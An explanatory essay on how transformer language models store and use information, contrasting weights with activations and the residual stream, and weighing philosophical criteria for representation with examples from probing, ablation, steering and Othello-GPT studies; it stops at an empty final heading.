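# Where representations reside in language models: parameters, activations and the geometry of the residual stream

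## Weights, activations and the residual stream

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that then stay the same whatever text the model processes. As the model processes a text, it computes other numbers, called activations, which differ from one text to the next. Researchers often report that a model represents something, such as the capital of France or the language of a passage, and they locate the representation sometimes in the weights and sometimes in the activations. The meaning of these claims depends on how weights and activations work together.

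Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the list the residual stream and treated it as a channel that passes information between all the layers. They traced the design to older networks, including highway networks and LSTMs, but most later work on the insides of transformers has adopted their view of it.

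### Vectors and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4). We can picture (3, 4) as an arrow from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up, with length √(9 + 16) = 5. The arrow's direction is the line through the origin that it lies on, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction but different lengths.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) · (1, 2) = 3 + 8 = 11. If one of the vectors has length 1, the inner product is how far the other extends along it, as in (3, 4) · (1, 0) = 3. Vectors at right angles have an inner product of zero. A matrix is a stack of rows, and multiplying a vector by it means taking the inner product with each row and listing the results. When people say that a layer "reads" a direction from the residual stream, they mean an inner product between a row of weights and a vector of activations.

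A subspace is the set of all vectors that result from scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. For example, the lists of three numbers with the form (a, b, 0) make up a two-dimensional subspace.

The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. Such a matrix is the outer product of two vectors, u and v, formed by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. It reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u, so its output is always a multiple of u, and the input determines only which multiple. If u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), the matrix has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Applied to (4, −1), it takes the inner product with v, which is 4 − 2 = 2, and returns 2u, or (6, 2). Applied to (2, −1), which is perpendicular to v, it returns (0, 0).

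### One token's path through the network

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". We can follow the token "it" through a small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The transformer has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and it can process up to 512 tokens of text at once.

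The embedding matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by copying the vector for "it" into the stream at that token's position. This vector is the same wherever "it" occurs, so it doesn't yet indicate whether "it" refers to the chicken or the road. Some models also add a vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. This one uses rotary encoding, which includes position when attention compares tokens and does not change the starting vector.

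Each layer then applies attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. In this model, each layer has six attention heads that run in parallel. A head has three matrices that turn the stream vector at a position into a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long. At "it", the head takes the inner product of the query with the key at every position so far, including "it", and divides each result by √128 to keep the scores moderate. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The head then multiplies each position's value by its share and adds the results. Suppose that only "chicken" and "road" matter, with scores of 1.1 and 0. Their shares are about 0.75 and 0.25, so if their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the head's result is (3, 1). A fourth matrix converts the result to 768 numbers,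 which the model adds to the stream at "it".

Information does not flow from later tokens to earlier ones. The model processes "it" before "tired", and Jurafsky and Martin remark that the vector at this point might carry aspects of both the chicken and the road.

Textbooks usually call the shares "attention weights", which can be confusing because only the matrices are weights. The shares change with every text, so they are activations, and Elhage and colleagues list them as such, along with the queries, keys and values.

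The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after attention and works on each position separately. One matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, a nonlinear function passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and a second matrix turns the 3,072 back into 768, which are added to the stream. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is a neuron. A neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, like a rank-one matrix with a nonlinear function between the reading and the writing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

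After all four layers have added to the stream, the unembedding matrix takes the inner product of the final stream vector with one vector for each vocabulary token. Softmax turns the resulting 50,277 scores into probabilities for the next token, here perhaps "was". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again at the new position. At the first layer, the stream vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. By the last layer, the unembedding can produce the prediction directly from the stream vector.

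### The stream as a running sum

Write h(l) for the stream vector at one position as it enters layer l. The layer's effect is then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here the attention output depends on h(l) at this position and earlier ones, and the MLP output depends on the sum of h(l) and the attention output. If we substitute the equation into itself layer by layer, the final vector of the four-layer model becomes a sum of nine terms: the embedding, four attention outputs and four MLP outputs. A layer cannot overwrite the stream and can remove earlier material only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads do this, freeing space for later use.

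The terms add, so their effects on the scores add too. Suppose the stream is two numbers wide, the embedding is (1, 0), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (0.5, −1). The total is (1.5, 1). If the unembedding vector for "was" is (2, 1), the score for "was" is 4. The embedding contributes 2, attention contributes 2 and the MLP contributes 0, because the effects of its two numbers cancel. A layer's contribution can also be isolated as h(l+1) − h(l), the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applied this to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found that the angle between a layer's contribution and the existing stream shifts abruptly around the middle of the network.

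The sum is exact for a completed run, but it cannot be used to predict what would have happened without one of its terms. Later layers compute their outputs from everything before them, so they would have added something different.

Normalisation makes a component's effect on later layers depend on what other components have written. Most current models rescale a copy of the stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, and again before the unembedding. This arrangement, which Jurafsky and Martin call prenorm, leaves the stream itself unchanged. (The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, so its stream was never a plain sum.) Elhage and colleagues showed that everything in the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights except the division by a single number, which depends on the whole vector. Suppose a component has written (5, 0) and normalisation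 scales vectors to length 1, so the next layer receives (1, 0). If another component now adds (0, 12), the stream becomes (5, 12), with length 13, and the first coordinate that the next layer receives falls from 1 to about 0.38, even though the first component's contribution has not changed.

Some large models of 2026 do not follow the equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream of four parallel vectors at each position. Before each layer, the model blends the four vectors into one input. Afterwards, it mixes the four with one another and adds the layer's output to each in a different proportion. The rows and columns of the mixing matrix sum to one, so mixing leaves the total of the four vectors unchanged, and that total still grows as a running sum of scaled outputs. However, no layer has to take the total as its input. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design,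 in which each layer receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs and can give some of them almost no weight. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version of this design, with ordinary sums within groups of four layers and the learned mixture between groups. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Results from ordinary transformers may therefore need to be retested on these designs.

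### How long each number lasts

Weights change only when someone trains or edits the model. Each layer of the small transformer has four 768 × 768 attention matrices and two 768 × 3,072 MLP matrices, which together contain about 7.1 million weights. The four layers contain about 28 million. The embedding adds about 39 million more, and the model reuses it as the unembedding.

A stream vector belongs to one position and one layer, and the next layer replaces it with the sum of that vector and the layer's own output. Counting the embedding and the four layer outputs at each position, a text of the maximum length, 512 tokens, produces 512 × 5 × 768 = 1,966,080 stream values, about 2 million against 28 million non-embedding weights. This ratio doesn't hold for all transformers, because the number of stream values grows with the length of the text while the number of weights stays fixed. The larger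 DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers and four stream vectors of 7,168 numbers at each position, and it accepts texts of up to a million tokens. A text of that length would produce roughly 1.8 trillion stream values, slightly more than the model's 1.6 trillion weights.

Keys and values fall between these extremes. No token affects the ones before it, so the keys and values at "chicken" stay the same however the sentence continues. The program can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. For the small model, the cache holds 6,144 numbers per token, or about 3.1 million for a full text. Once the model has finished with a position, its stream vectors are discarded. Nearly all the information later positions can get from it is in the cache, and the rest comes through the choice of the next token.

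A cache normally lasts as long as the text it belongs to, but DeepSeek-V4 writes cached entries to disk and reuses them when another request begins with the same words. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later report from the company, separates the cache in fast memory during a run from the persistent cache on disk or in ordinary memory. It reports that the part of the cache that spans the whole text takes 890 bytes per token, partly because several layers share the same keys and values. A cached key on disk may outlive the conversation that produced it, but it is still an activation, because a different opening would have produced a different key.

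The same criterion, whether a number depends on the input, also classifies less obvious cases. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, because a routing step selects a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. The input affects which weights the model uses but not their values, so the unused ones are still weights. The model also mixes its four stream vectors with a matrix that looks and functions like a weight matrix. However, it computes this matrix at each position from the stream and a set of fixed numbers, so the matrix is an activation, while the fixed numbers are weights.

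### Probes, ablation and steering

Most of the evidence about representations comes from a few basic experiments on these numbers. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to recover a property from activations, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. A linear probe takes the inner product of a stream vector with a learned direction and compares the result with a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the information can be extracted from the activations. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that the model may still not use it.

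To find out whether the model does, researchers intervene by changing an internal number and observing the output. Ablation removes something, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Ablating the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Steering adds a vector. Moving the same state two units along (1, 0) gives (5, 4), which the later layers then process. Barez and colleagues cite a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but they warn that such a result does not mean the direction is the only or the complete representation of refusal.

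Ablation also works on weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrices of their small model into rank-one pieces and test which pieces the model can do without on a given input. In those tests, each deletion applies to one input at a time. Deleting a piece from the stored matrix, however, changes the model for every text it processes afterwards, whereas steering ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

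## What makes an internal state a representation

In machine learning, a representation is any internal encoding of data that a model can use in its computations, as Landau and Keren note in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Every vector in the residual stream is a representation in this sense, so finding one requires no experiment. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists use the word more strictly. For them, a representation stands for something, and the fact that it does so helps explain the system's behaviour.

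The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that the looser usage was making the word meaningless. He argued that researchers were calling almost any causal intermediary between a network's input and output a representation, and that the representational theory of mind was becoming a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If the word means no more than this, saying that layer 20 represents the capital of France means only that layer 20 affects the answer.

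### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. The lines on a street map are a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is their content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends this distinction to AI researchers, who often use "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points to both uses in a 2020 paper on image classifiers. The paper describes features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features" such as heads, which are parts of the image. It is clearer to keep "feature" for the property that a model tracks and to call the state that encodes it the vehicle.

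Identifying a representation's vehicle may not settle its content. We might know which neuron responds to pictures of dogs without knowing whether it tracks dogs or fluffy things. One vehicle can also have several contents, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The same activations might encode both whether a noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of its sentence.

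### Yetman's four conditions

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) answers Ramsey's complaint with four conditions, called information, exploitability, behaviour and role. A state that meets all four for some feature represents that feature. Yetman leaves open whether every representation must meet them.

Information means that the state carries mutual information about the feature. The entropy H of a variable is the average surprise at learning its value, and mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces the entropy of another:

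I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here R is the state, z is the feature, and H(z | R) is the entropy of z that remains once R is known. Suppose half of a model's input texts are English and half are French, so the language has an entropy of 1 bit. If an activation is positive for 90% of the English texts and negative for 90% of the French ones, knowing its sign reduces the entropy to about 0.47 bits, so the sign carries about 0.53 bits of information about the language.

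Yetman explains the other conditions with a map of Toronto. Exploitability means that the system can adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that fits the content. A driver who navigates by the map can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk could not.

The behaviour condition requires that exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, whether or not those changes ever occur. It does not have to be successful. A driver who always lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still counts as a representation.

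The role condition requires the state to be a working part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The driver's map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but nothing the driver does depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it. This condition is the main answer to Ramsey's worry, because nearly everything carries information about something.

### The possibility of error

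Harding also requires information and use, but she adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. She imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would shift the relevant state towards its value for nouns, without changing anything else it encodes, and check whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

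Yetman drops this requirement because misrepresentation does not always explain failure. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly will still serve a driver who keeps to the highways. But this is not a strong objection to Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and the map does contain errors.

The possibility of error matters because correlation alone cannot account for it. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is never wrong. Many philosophers answer that a state represents what evolution or learning has given it the function of tracking. In a language model, training could provide that function.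 *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes that experiments on activations cannot establish such a function without a theory of what determines content.

Next-token prediction rewards states that track grammar, but it is less obvious that it selects for states whose function is to track the world beyond the text. Millière and Buckner mention the proposal that later training on human preferences does select for such states, because people prefer factually accurate answers.

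The two accounts also differ over tasks. Harding asks whether a system represents a property for a particular task, while Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. In practice the difference is small, since Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the task and the environment. For example, BERT often judges that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the other's words. This shortcut works on some test sets and fails on others, so whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust depends on which results we want to explain.

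### Could a model just look up its answers?

A sceptic could accept these definitions but deny that language models meet them. A look-up table, which pairs each input with an output, can compute any finite function, so a model might have memorised what to write. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by searching a database of every possible exchange. Language models are not literally like this, according to Millière and Buckner. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that is not in their training data.

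Yetman considers a more flexible rival explanation, in which a model draws at random from memorised patterns. A table returns only what it contains, so one that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for success on inputs the model cannot have memorised, and relies on two experiments.

Researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data and tested the model on the full game, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for a version trained without that omission. In another study, researchers gave a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. Its top three answers included the right name 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers rotated the whole colour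 space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random. These results suggest that the model relied on the relations.

These results rule out a lookup table of complete inputs, but not every kind of memorisation. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that models interpolate between memorised examples and fail on tasks too unlike those examples. A new Othello game may still be made up of familiar local patterns.

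Yetman replies to a similar proposal, the fuzzy table, which groups inputs that resemble one another. A translator that groups words by pairs of letters would put the unseen word "kitty" with "kitten" and return the French *chaton*. Yetman argues that such a system is representational because it compares its input with stored representations of letter pairs. Yetman responds in much the same way to Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to blurry JPEGs, arguing that compression may be how the models form representations. The reply to the fuzzy table is fair, but it weakens the conclusion, because if letter pairs are enough, a model can have representations and still be as shallow as the sceptic thinks.

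Training offers some evidence against pure memorisation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to succeed on new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity rise during memorisation and fall as it generalises. This pattern is hard to explain if the network only adds entries to a table, though it doesn't show how a large model performs any particular task.

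Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system uses a representation. Yetman imagines a driver who must collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at every junction. To find out which, we would have to look inside the car. The equivalent for a language model is to examine its activations.

### Othello-GPT

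In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the state of the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can move, and it learned to predict legal moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board.

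*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the study that introduced the model, recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. Linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a square was black, white or empty, their linear probe asked whether it was "mine" (the player to move), "yours" or empty. They measured accuracy at eight successive points in the stream, and four of them gave these percentages:

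| Probe | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 5 | Point 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained model | 37.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product mt. On a plot, the black cases lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates them. A linear probe therefore cannot get the colour from m and t, but a nonlinear probe can compute it by multiplying them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,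 cite this case as evidence that the choice of feature is crucial. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location, feature and dataset.

The successful linear probe is good evidence for Yetman's information and exploitability conditions, because the model's own layers also read the stream through inner products. To test the behaviour and role conditions, Nanda and colleagues intervened on the stream. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. When the intervention erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

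The same study found signs that the model does not depend on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Interventions on the board still worked in these late positions, with an average error of 0.11, so the model seems to use several ways to predict moves at once.

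This was early evidence from a small model of a closed game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the probe results easier to interpret by comparing each probe with a floor, the accuracy achievable by knowing where discs have been placed without working out any flips. The headroom is the distance from this floor to the best possible score. For example, with a floor of 80% and a ceiling of 100%, a probe that scores 90% recovers half of the headroom. The linear probe for black and white scored about 75%, which is below the floor, so its apparent partial success is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% of the headroom.

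*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of OthelloGPT, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the model does not use a single consistent algorithm for this update. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. This counts against the idea that the model understands the game as a coherent whole, but not against the claim that it represents the board, since a state can represent the board however it was computed. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the model searches through future moves for a win. This is unsurprising, because its training games consisted of random legal moves, and planning would not have helped to predict them.

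### When probes and interventions mislead

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first determines the model's answer, and the second tracks the language of the text perfectly, but no later layer uses it. The state would meet the information condition for language, because a probe could recover the language from it, but it would not meet the role condition, because ablating the second number would not change the model's output.

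However, a state can play a role even when ablating it has no effect. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, and would still have burned down with only one of them. Similarly, a model with two routes to an answer may still give that answer when a researcher removes one. Researchers can test for this by rerunning the model on the same input with each route removed separately, then with both removed.

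A powerful probe may compute a feature that its user then attributes to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the first Othello probes, which were nonlinear and might have computed the board themselves. The algebra above shows how this could have happened with colour. If the stream encodes "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, a nonlinear probe can report black or white even if no part of the model computes the colour. One precaution is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its success on the real labels is only weak evidence that the model represents the feature.

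Using only linear probes creates the opposite risk, because they may miss information that a model uses, such as a character count encoded along a curve. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read a state, and to choose the simplest probes that succeed.

Even a simple probe may detect a different feature from the one its user intended. Yetman discusses an experiment in which probes separated true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA model. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. That may satisfy the information condition, but it doesn't make truth the content of the state.

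Interventions have a similar weakness, because changing one internal state can disturb several things it represents. Harding describes a test of whether BERT uses the number of a noun to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". If the edit that removes the number also scrambles the grammatical structure, a wrong verb is weak evidence that BERT was using the number. Her control condition requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same results before and after the edit. Researchers can't check every other property, so in practice they test the ones they think of.

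An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. Probes for different variants sometimes had only moderately similar directions, yet adding one game's direction changed the predictions in a second game almost as well as adding the second game's own direction. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction the model uses, adding five units of it moves the state three units along the model's direction and four units perpendicular to it. A large enough push could therefore produce the expected response even though the direction is wrong. The paper also warns that adding a vector at every layer, as the 2023 study did, may intervene too much.

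Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers held a bridge-related activation at ten times its original value. Beckmann and Queloz rightly take this as confirmation that the activation has causal effects. Smaller changes within the activation's normal range are better evidence of its ordinary role, which is a separate question.

### Realists, instrumentalists and sceptics

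People who accept all of these results still disagree about what it means for a model to have latent, or hidden, representations. Realists think the representations exist in the model and experiments discover them. Beckmann and Queloz lean toward realism, arguing that models form internal structures that work much as concepts do in people. They look for three signs: a state should respond to its feature, it should respond most strongly to that feature alone, and changing the state should affect the output. Results from Othello-GPT support realism, because researchers used the "mine or yours" hypothesis to work out which vector to add and correctly predict which moves would follow.

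An instrumentalist treats talk of representations as a tool and asks how well it works. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) partly adopt this view in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like. The state should track the truth, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it does, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. They also want the state to be useful to researchers, so one that works like a belief but that nobody can interpret would fall short. A realist will object that what a state represents can't depend on whether anyone can read it.

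Harding describes, but does not adopt, the most sceptical view, that talk of representations in language models is mistaken. On this view, we could describe a model's arithmetic, or how its outputs depend on its inputs, but no explanation in terms of representations would be true. The view is hard to reconcile with the Othello interventions. A narrower scepticism about particular claims is easier to defend. Large models trained on different data tend to arrange their inputs in similar ways, and some researchers have concluded that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that we cannot learn from such similarity what any state represents. They cite later work, from 2026, in which much of the similarity disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow. They advise studying what the later parts of a network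 do with a state.

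## Do weights represent anything?

The Othello interventions changed activations. Othello-GPT has no activations between games, yet it plays the next game as well as the last, so whatever it learned about Othello must persist in its weights.

The idea that weights store information is older than language models. Connectionism, a movement in cognitive science, tries to explain intelligence with networks of simple connected units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, classical theories held that the mind stores information as strings of symbols, while connectionists hold that a network stores it in its weights, the strengths of its connections. On this view, a language model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France lies in its weights. This leaves open whether the weights represent the fact, as a sentence in an atlas does, or only cause the model to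 represent it when someone asks.

### A network that stores sixteen facts

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what this kind of storage would mean for beliefs. They argued that everyday psychology assumes "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs are separate states with contents, and that one can affect behaviour while another does not. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says he slept at the hotel and came back by train, so Clouseau could use either belief to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which belief he used.

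Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a small network that did not seem to fit this picture. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 weights. Each input was a string of ones and zeros that encoded a sentence, such as "Dogs have fur" or "Fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. None of the sixteen sentences the network learned had weights of its own, because each answer depended on many weights that also contributed to many other answers. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence played a part in a particular answer.

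Network B was trained on the same sentences as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In a database, this would add one entry, but the two networks differed throughout their weights. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same sentences.

They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They took no position on whether memory does work this way. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, a reply to this line of argument, points out that quantum physics does not support our everyday picture of tables and chairs either, yet nobody concludes that tables and chairs don't exist.

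The difficulty is that different sentences share the same weights in Network A, not that the network scatters its information. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but we can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden system of separate storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that one was likely. This concession matters more now that researchers can edit individual facts in a language model's weights, with mixed success.

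### Clusters of activations

Some critics looked for the beliefs in Network A's activations instead of its weights. Each sentence produces its own pattern across the four hidden units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas a belief can last for years, as your belief that kangaroos are marsupials probably has.

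In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges both sides to say exactly which entities in a network are supposed to have content. He proposes clusters of activation patterns, as he had in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). Each occurrence of a representation is a pattern across a whole layer, and two patterns are the same representation if they fall in the same cluster. In a layer of two units, for example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) might belong to a cluster for dogs, and (0.2, 0.9) to a cluster for cats. Clusters form during training, so the theory can explain how a network acquires a new representation.

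On this account, the weights determine where the clusters lie but are not themselves vehicles. This partly answers the point about kangaroos, because the region where a cluster forms stays the same as long as the weights do. But when the model is not processing input, the weights physically persist, while the region is only a set of possible activations.

### The argument against weights

Someone who thinks that only activations represent could argue as follows:

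1. A representation occurs during processing, at a particular time.
2. A weight is in place for every input.
3. Therefore, no weight is a representation.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that representations can be stored. A closed atlas, for example, still represents Paris as the capital of France. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner accordingly describes content as something a vehicle may carry or store, as well as something that occurs in it.

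A defender of the premise can reply that the atlas counts because someone can open it and read that sentence. Similarly, in classical models of memory, the system copies a stored sentence into its working memory. A language model, by contrast, multiplies activations by most of its weights and never copies those weights into the residual stream. The embedding matrix is an exception, because the model copies its vector for "Paris" into the stream whenever that token occurs. If the copy represents something, it is hard to see why the original does not. So at least some weights are good candidates for stored representations, although the "Paris" vector is tied to a token and is not by itself a statement of fact about France.

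The second premise is true, but it supports the conclusion only if something constant cannot carry information. In one sense it can't, because a model's weights are the same whether the text is English or French, so they don't meet the information condition for the language of the text.

The result changes if we compare models with different training. Suppose we train 100 models on ordinary text and another 100 on text edited to make Lyon the capital of France. For a model picked at random, the capital of France given in its training text has an entropy of 1 bit. If we can always identify that city from the weights, they carry the whole bit. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes a field that studies weights this way, as data that reflect a network's task, architecture and training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also allows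 that the correlations relevant to a state's content may be those that held during training. Weights could therefore represent things that stay the same across inputs, such as the capital of France, but not the topic of the current prompt.

A weight that is always present may not always have an effect, as with the unused experts in DeepSeek-V4. So it can make sense to ask whether a group of weights contributed to one answer and not to another, as we do about Clouseau's beliefs. This doesn't establish whether any such group corresponds to a single fact.

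The conclusion also applies only to single weights. A group of weights might represent something even if no single weight does, just as a sentence can state a fact that none of its letters states.

### Weights as templates

In 1997 Ramsey raised a different objection, that calling weights representations explains nothing. In a classical program, a particular rule governs a particular step, but a trained network superimposes everything it has learned on the same weights, so we cannot match particular weights to particular steps.

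In *How do connectionist networks compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) thought that activations could not fully explain how a network computes, because the patterns in a hidden layer are themselves products of processing. The weights determine which pattern each input produces, so O'Brien and Opie looked for representational content in the weights.

O'Brien and Opie trained small networks to classify colours as red, green or blue. The input was 61 numbers giving the light reflected by a coloured card at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. Each network had three hidden units and learned from about 25 examples of each colour. They then plotted the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit. In a typical network, one unit's weights had roughly the shape of the average red spectrum, another's matched the average green and the third's matched the average blue. A hidden unit takes the inner product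 of its weights with the input, so the weights work as a template, and the unit's activity reflects how well the input matches it. O'Brien and Opie concluded that the weights represent the average spectra and that their content shapes the processing.

The way networks learn helps to explain the resemblance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives a simple learning rule for the weight between an input unit and an output unit:

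change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input

If the input is (2, 1), the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights change by (0.2, 0.1), which is a scaled copy of the input. Backpropagation, the method that trains networks with hidden layers, calculates the error differently, but each example still changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the input that unit receives. In basic backpropagation, the unit's final weights are therefore its random starting weights plus a sum of scaled copies of the inputs it received during training.

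This is good evidence that weights carry information about training, but weaker evidence that they represent anything. The pins of a lock match the ridges of its key, and this match determines whether the lock opens, but few people would say the lock represents the key. Language models raise a further problem, because a template built from their inputs would resemble patterns in text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers what it would take for structural resemblances to give such a model content about the world.

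### Dispositional and occurrent beliefs

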